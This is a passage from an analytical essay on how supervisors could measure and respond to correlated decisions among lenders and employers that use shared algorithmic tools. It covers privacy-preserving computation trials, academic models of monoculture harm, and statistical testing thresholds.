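The same paper sets out three protocols for computing the correlation between two firms' private figures. Two use a third party that helps with the arithmetic without learning anything meaningful, and the third uses heavier cryptography instead. All three require the firms' lists to be in the same order, as monthly totals and answers to a reference portfolio of test cases already are. Two lenders could therefore learn how often they agreed on 1,000 test applications without showing each other their answers.

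The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) ran the largest official experiment, which concerned money laundering. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the first phase used artificial data on more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The report on that phase, *Project Aurora* (2023), compares four ways for banks to work together. In the centralised versions, banks encrypted customers' identifiers and added noise to the transactions before sending both to a common server. In the decentralised version, each bank trained a model on its own records and shared only the updates to the model, a technique called federated learning.

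The central server for all six countries found about 75% of the launderers, and national servers found about 60%. The best arrangement found three times as many as banks using fixed rules on their own data, with 80% fewer false alarms. The comparisons with banks working alone don't show how much of the gain came from sharing, because those banks also had no machine learning.

The experiment suggests that a server can link encrypted account identifiers from many banks and still find useful patterns. The decentralised version helped each bank find launderers among its own customers but could miss the links between launderers at different banks. Likewise, if lenders shared only updates to a model, nobody could count the people whom all of them had refused.

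Trials since then have moved slowly towards real data. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* began a second phase in 2025, with a call for case studies and an October workshop in Stockholm. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. A fraud model trained across the banks was twice as effective as one trained on a single bank's data.

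Singapore has gone further by using actual transactions. Five banks are securely pooling data so that AI models can find scams that no single bank can see (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to begin designing the permanent system, including its governance, in early 2027.

A closer precedent for matching people is JOCONDE, a two-year project that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, started in April 2024 to specify and demonstrate a system for processing confidential individual records across organisations. Cybernetica, the contractor, combined secure multi-party computation with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that the computer's owner cannot look into. Each party receives only the final result of a calculation agreed in advance, which is what a supervisor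 would need to count refusals.

None of these trials measured the correlation between firms' decisions. They make the technical obstacles look manageable, but a supervisor would still face several non-technical ones.

### Objections

Firms may submit false data, which is harder to detect when the data is hidden. If one of the five copying lenders sends random refusals instead of its real ones, keeping its refusal rate at 20%, the measured number of people with five refusals falls from 602 to about 122 in 10,000, though the true number is unchanged.

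Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee truthful inputs. They argue that privacy makes honesty more likely, because a firm whose figures stay hidden gains nothing by lying. That is plausible for a bank that does not want rivals to see its loans, but less so for a vendor's clients, which might all face new regulation if the combined figure were high. To check the inputs, the supervisor could have each lender submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its file before the exercise. Examiners could later confirm that the file still matched the fingerprint and compare a random sample of its entries with the lender's real decisions.

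Collusion is another weakness. If four of five lenders shared their figures, they could subtract them from the total and learn the fifth's. In the matching protocol, the two operators could combine their shares to see every coded person's refusals, and with the key from just one lender they could identify those people. Abbe and colleagues assume that nobody colludes, and Kohli does not address collusion beyond the standard assumptions. The best protection is probably to choose operators with different interests and legal duties. A supervisor that acts as an operator should also be barred from demanding the key.

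The law may treat coded records as personal data. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that encryption does not necessarily make data anonymous, because whoever has the key can identify people. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone. That may help operators without a key, but lenders know who their applicants are and would still need a legal basis for taking part. In the US, the CFPB would have to determine whether a keyed code falls under the ban on using its monitoring power to collect identifiable financial information.

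The supervisor also cannot investigate a warning with the data that produced it. If the table shows 602 people with five refusals when the baseline is three people, the supervisor does not know who they are, whether they could have repaid, or which factors counted against them in the vendor's tool. The supervisor could plan some follow-up counts in advance, such as separate tables for low-risk applicants, but each would use up more of the privacy allowance.

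If the lenders got the 602 codes back, each could find those people in its own files, but it would also learn that every other lender had refused them. The supervisor would do better to use the count to decide where to look next. It could then demand a sample of full records from the lenders concerned under its legal powers, or give them all the same test cases, which requires no real applicant's data.

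## How much correlation should worry a supervisor?

A supervisor can't decide whether to act just from finding a correlation of 0.3 between lenders' refusals, because lenders would agree completely if they all judged every applicant perfectly, and might agree only moderately even if they shared a serious flaw. The supervisor needs to know how much harm the agreement does and who suffers it, and researchers disagree about both.

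### Agreement in truth and agreement in error

Suppose 1,000 people apply to two lenders, and 200 of them would default. Each lender refuses 90% of those 200 people and 10% of the other 800, or 260 in total. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, they both refuse 162 people who would default and 8 who would repay. The phi correlation between their decisions is then 0.53.

Two less accurate lenders also refuse 260 people each, but only 120 of each lender's 260 would default. If the lenders' mistakes have a correlation of 0.45, phi is again 0.53. But now 76 people who would repay are refused by both lenders, compared with 8 in the first case, and 54 people who will default get loans from both, compared with 2.

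Shared mistakes are clearly harmful, because a lender with independent judgement would have corrected some of them. But when two lenders rightly refuse someone, a third could disagree only by making a bad loan. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, therefore call algorithms correlated only if their errors are correlated, since accurate algorithms would agree anyway.

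### Can a more accurate tool lead to worse hires?

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a tool can leave all the firms that use it worse off, even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same candidates. Each firm can either rank the candidates independently or use a more accurate ranking that is identical for everyone who uses it.

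If both firms use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second gets the tool's second choice. With its own ranking, it would still get its first choice whenever the two rankings disagreed about who was best. Under the conditions of the proof, that person is better on average than the second choice on a single list.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 60% of the time. Using one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, the average value of a firm's hire is:

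| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the tool | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the tool, whether or not the other uses it. But each averages 6.18 when both use it, compared with 6.21 when neither does. Neither firm could discover this by checking the tool's accuracy, because the tool is more accurate.

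The losses in the published examples are small. In one, with three candidates, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The losses also occur only when the tool is just slightly better than the firms' own judgement. In the example above, the loss disappears once the tool puts the best candidate first about 61% of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

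*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss from monoculture in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the strongest counterexample. They note that some hires cost more than they produce, in which case a shared tool can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

### Who gains and who loses?

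*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many firms with a fixed number of jobs. Each candidate's score is their true value plus a random error. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, and candidates accept the offer they like best. A candidate has only one score if the firms share a tool, but if the firms use separate tools, the candidate has a score at each firm and needs only one high score to get a job.

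Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs at 25 firms. If candidates' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors between −0.5 and 0.5, Peng and Garg's formulas give these chances of getting a job:

| Candidate's true rank | Shared tool | 25 independent tools |
|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | 30% | 0% |
| 55th percentile | 55% | 90% |
| 70th percentile | 70% | 99.9% |
| 95th percentile | 95% | Almost 100% |

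Whether the firms share a tool or use separate ones, 500 people get jobs and 500 do not. The shared tool leaves out more of the strong candidates because one unlucky score counts against them at every firm, so firms hire weaker staff.

Some people gain from the shared tool. Weaker candidates have a better chance, and everyone who is hired works at their favourite firm, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all. People who can submit only a few applications are also at less of a disadvantage, because additional applications do not help when every firm has the same score. Peng and Garg cite college admissions, where students who sent at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

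The benefit of separate tools depends on how their errors are distributed. According to Peng and Garg's 2024 version, if errors are occasionally enormous, separate tools can end up selecting people at random, because the highest of a candidate's many scores is then mostly luck.

### Does a shared tool shut more people out?

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when they cover a whole sector. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the other applicants, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. But if nearly every employer uses a tool with an equally arbitrary rule, the same people lose access to an important part of life, and that harm requires a justification that an arbitrary rule can't provide.

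Creel and Hellman expect such rules because machine-learning tools can learn chance patterns from their training data. If the few graduates of one college in the data happened to be bad employees, a tool might reject that college's graduates at every company that uses it. They add that even an accurate rule may not justify exclusion on this scale if it only serves the companies' own aims. They propose choosing at random among models that are about equally accurate but reject different people.

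In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, the latter a co-author of the 2021 proof about hiring, doubt that monoculture shuts more people out. They point out that the runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next, even if both use the same ranking. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share a tool.

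They also doubt that a shared tool is more likely to exclude a whole social group. A shared tool that ranked one group last would exclude it everywhere, which separate tools might not do. But if no tool is that biased, only separate tools could exclude a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings. A shared tool might also make discrimination easier to detect, because there is only one ranking to examine.

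Creel's best reply, in later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, is that a résumé gets a real chance only if a person reads it, so a shared screening tool denies some people any chance at all. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing the screen does little for someone who doesn't get the job. A supervisor can avoid taking sides by recording both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions.

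The argument about fixed numbers also does not apply to every market. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. But a lender can lend less if few applicants pass its cut-off, and a bank that refuses someone an account does not need to accept someone else. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if firms accept everyone above a fixed score, a person has a better chance with separate tools. In those markets, shared refusals can increase the number of people shut out, while in markets with a fixed number of places they mainly change who is shut out.

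Hedden and Raghavan find that concern for people's agency gives reasons both for and against monoculture. If one firm passed its scores straight to the next, a rejected candidate could not learn from the rejection and do better. They consider that an extreme form of monoculture, although pymetrics came close to it by reusing applicants' game results. A single tool also gives people one target to game. But separate tools favor people who can send many applications.

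Hedden and Raghavan find the objections about information more convincing. Separate tools can collectively identify better candidates, and they explore more, because a candidate whom one tool overlooks may get a chance elsewhere. In simulations with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, firms that started with separate information made better hires than firms that started with the same information. A shared tool that combined all the separate information did better still. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could easily build such a tool, but they also doubt that separate tools would be fully independent, since people and algorithms often make the same mistakes.

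### When customers pay for correlation

Jo and colleagues model two firms that sell the same product and use an algorithm to decide which customers get a discount. Suppose each firm's algorithm is right 70% of the time about whether a customer would pay the full price. Among customers who can't afford the full price, both firms wrongly withhold the discount 9% of the time if their errors are independent, and 30% of the time if they use the same algorithm. Customers who would pay the full price also lose, because the chance that at least one firm offers them a discount falls from 51% with independent errors to 30% with a shared algorithm.

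Firms may prefer to share an algorithm, even a less accurate one. When customers are sensitive to price, a firm that charges the full price risks losing them to a competitor's discount, and a shared algorithm removes that risk. In one case in the model, both firms earn more with a shared algorithm that is 60% accurate than with independent ones that are 72% accurate.

The model has only two prices, and Jo and colleagues present it as an illustration, not as evidence about a real market. Firms in the model also prefer independence when customers care little about price. But the model shows that agreement between algorithms can hurt customers even when they agree because both are accurate. If neither firm gained by undercutting the other, two perfectly accurate algorithms would charge the full price to everyone willing to pay it.

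### Why statistical significance is a poor alarm

In all these arguments, the harm from correlation depends on how large the correlation is and who is harmed. A significance test shows only whether chance could explain the correlation. With a million shared applicants, a correlation of 0.002 is significant at the 5% level. If two lenders each refuse 20% of those applicants, that correlation adds about 320 people to the 40,000 whom both would refuse by chance. *Too Big to Fail*, an article on research with very large samples, describes how p-values in such samples quickly fall to zero and can lend support to results of no practical importance.

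US guidance on employment discrimination offers a better model, because it counts a gap between groups as adverse impact only if the gap is both large and statistically significant. A supervisor could likewise decide in advance that a vendor effect below 0.05, for example, is too small to pursue, and raise an alarm only when the whole 95% interval is above that value. If two lenders share 1,000 applicants, an estimate of 0.10 has an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.16, so the supervisor should collect more data. With 100,000 applicants, the interval is about 0.09 to 0.11, so the supervisor should raise an alarm. The supervisor has to choose the 0.05 threshold by judging harm, because no statistical method can determine it.

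### Testing thousands of pairs

With 100 firms, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If all the firms were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would still flag about 248 by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a pair needs a p-value below about 0.00001. This nearly eliminates false alarms but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits false alarms to, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged pairs. The supervisor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its position in the list) / 4,950. It flags that pair and every pair before it.

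Suppose 25 of the 100 firms share a vendor, which makes 300 pairs. Each pair of firms shares 1,000 applicants, and the vendor adds 0.15 to the correlation. On average, the results would be:

| Method | p-value needed | Real effects flagged (of 300) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 299 | 233 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | About 0.003 | 289 | 14 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00001 | 189 | Almost always 0 |

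Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when they tested pymetrics positions for racial disparities. The correction reduced the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

The corrections do not help if the supervisor tests the wrong hypothesis. Lenders use similar credit files, so nearly all 4,950 pairs might fail a test of independence, and statistically those failures would not be false alarms. The supervisor should instead compare each pair's agreement with the level expected if the two firms did not share a vendor.

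*Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* applies this principle to investors. In its example, two pairs of investors each share 50 securities, but the method flags only the pair with smaller portfolios, because smaller portfolios are less likely to overlap that much by chance. A single threshold for every pair would have treated the two pairs alike. The number of flagged links per institution rose in the years before the 2008 crisis and peaked a few months before prices began to fall, though the data contain only one large crisis.

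Flagged pairs have firms in common, so they are not separate discoveries. The 300 real effects in the example also have a single cause. The supervisor should therefore group the flagged pairs by vendor and investigate the vendor.

### Four possible yardsticks

**The level before AI.** The supervisor could ask whether lenders agree more than they did before they adopted AI tools. This comparison would be easy for firms to understand, but using it means accepting the old level. Many lenders already relied on the same credit scores, and some of the people they all refused might have repaid. A rise in agreement can also be a good sign if it comes from better predictions, so the comparison is best used to prompt questions.

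A supervisor can compare the correlation among firms that share a vendor with the correlation among similar firms that use different vendors. This comparison is more useful for deciding whether the vendor is responsible, because both groups face the same economy, but it is a poor measure of harm. If every vendor's tool makes the same mistakes, the difference between the groups will be zero, however many people those mistakes affect.

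**The number of people whom every firm refuses.** This is the most direct measure of harm to individuals. The supervisor should try to count separately the people who would have repaid the loan or done the job well. In a market with a fixed number of places, a shared tool might cause strong candidates to be refused everywhere instead of weak ones, without changing the total. The count also leaves out loans that every lender wrongly approves.

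**The loss if the shared model fails.** Suppose one model decides 30% of €200 billion in new mortgages, and an error adds two percentage points to the losses on those loans. The extra loss is €1.2 billion, which the supervisor can compare with the lenders' capital. If the model decided only 3% of the mortgages, the extra loss would be €120 million, even if its clients' decisions were just as correlated. The result depends heavily on the assumed error, but this is the only one of the four yardsticks that covers a failure that has not yet happened. For trading, Kohli's fragility index is a closer equivalent, since it forecast simulated market falls much better than correlation did.

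A supervisor concerned about applicants should give the most weight to the number of good applicants whom every firm refuses, and use the comparison between vendors to find out why. A supervisor concerned about financial stability should start with the potential loss.

### What should happen after a warning?

The right threshold also depends on what the supervisor will do when correlation exceeds it. If a follow-up test costs €100,000 and catching a real problem would save €5 million, the test is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right, so the supervisor can accept many false alarms at that stage.

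A supervisor needs much stronger evidence to make 25 lenders replace a tool than to investigate it, because a mistake could leave them all with worse decisions. Even the threat of replacement might lead vendors to hide the correlation by adding random variation to their scores, which would make the scores less accurate. But if the supervisor misses a harmful correlation, people may be unable to borrow for years, and lenders may discover a shared misjudgement of risk only when they all lose money at once. The supervisor should therefore have a low threshold for investigating and a high one for intervening.

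Different warnings call for different checks:

| Warning | Further check | Harmless explanation to look for |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's clients agree unusually often | Give its clients and similar firms the same borderline cases, some with known answers | The clients have similar customers |
| Every firm refuses many of the same people | Trace what happened to a sample of them, or have firms accept a few at random | Most would have defaulted or done the job badly |
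| Several firms tighten in the same week | Get the vendor's update dates and replay old cases through both versions | A new rule or bad economic news |
| Competing firms charge the same customers high prices | Compare each firm's tool with those it rejected | Each firm chose the most accurate tool |
| One model decides much of a market, but correlation is low | Estimate the losses from a specific error in the model | Lenders' own limits would stop the losses early |

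The check for pricing comes from Jo and colleagues' analysis of US competition law. Setting similar prices is not illegal by itself, but courts look for additional evidence of collusion, such as a firm acting against its own interests. Jo and colleagues argue that choosing a less accurate model to match a competitor could be such evidence. A supervisor that found such a choice would need to involve the competition authority, since the firms might be following all the rules on lending or hiring.
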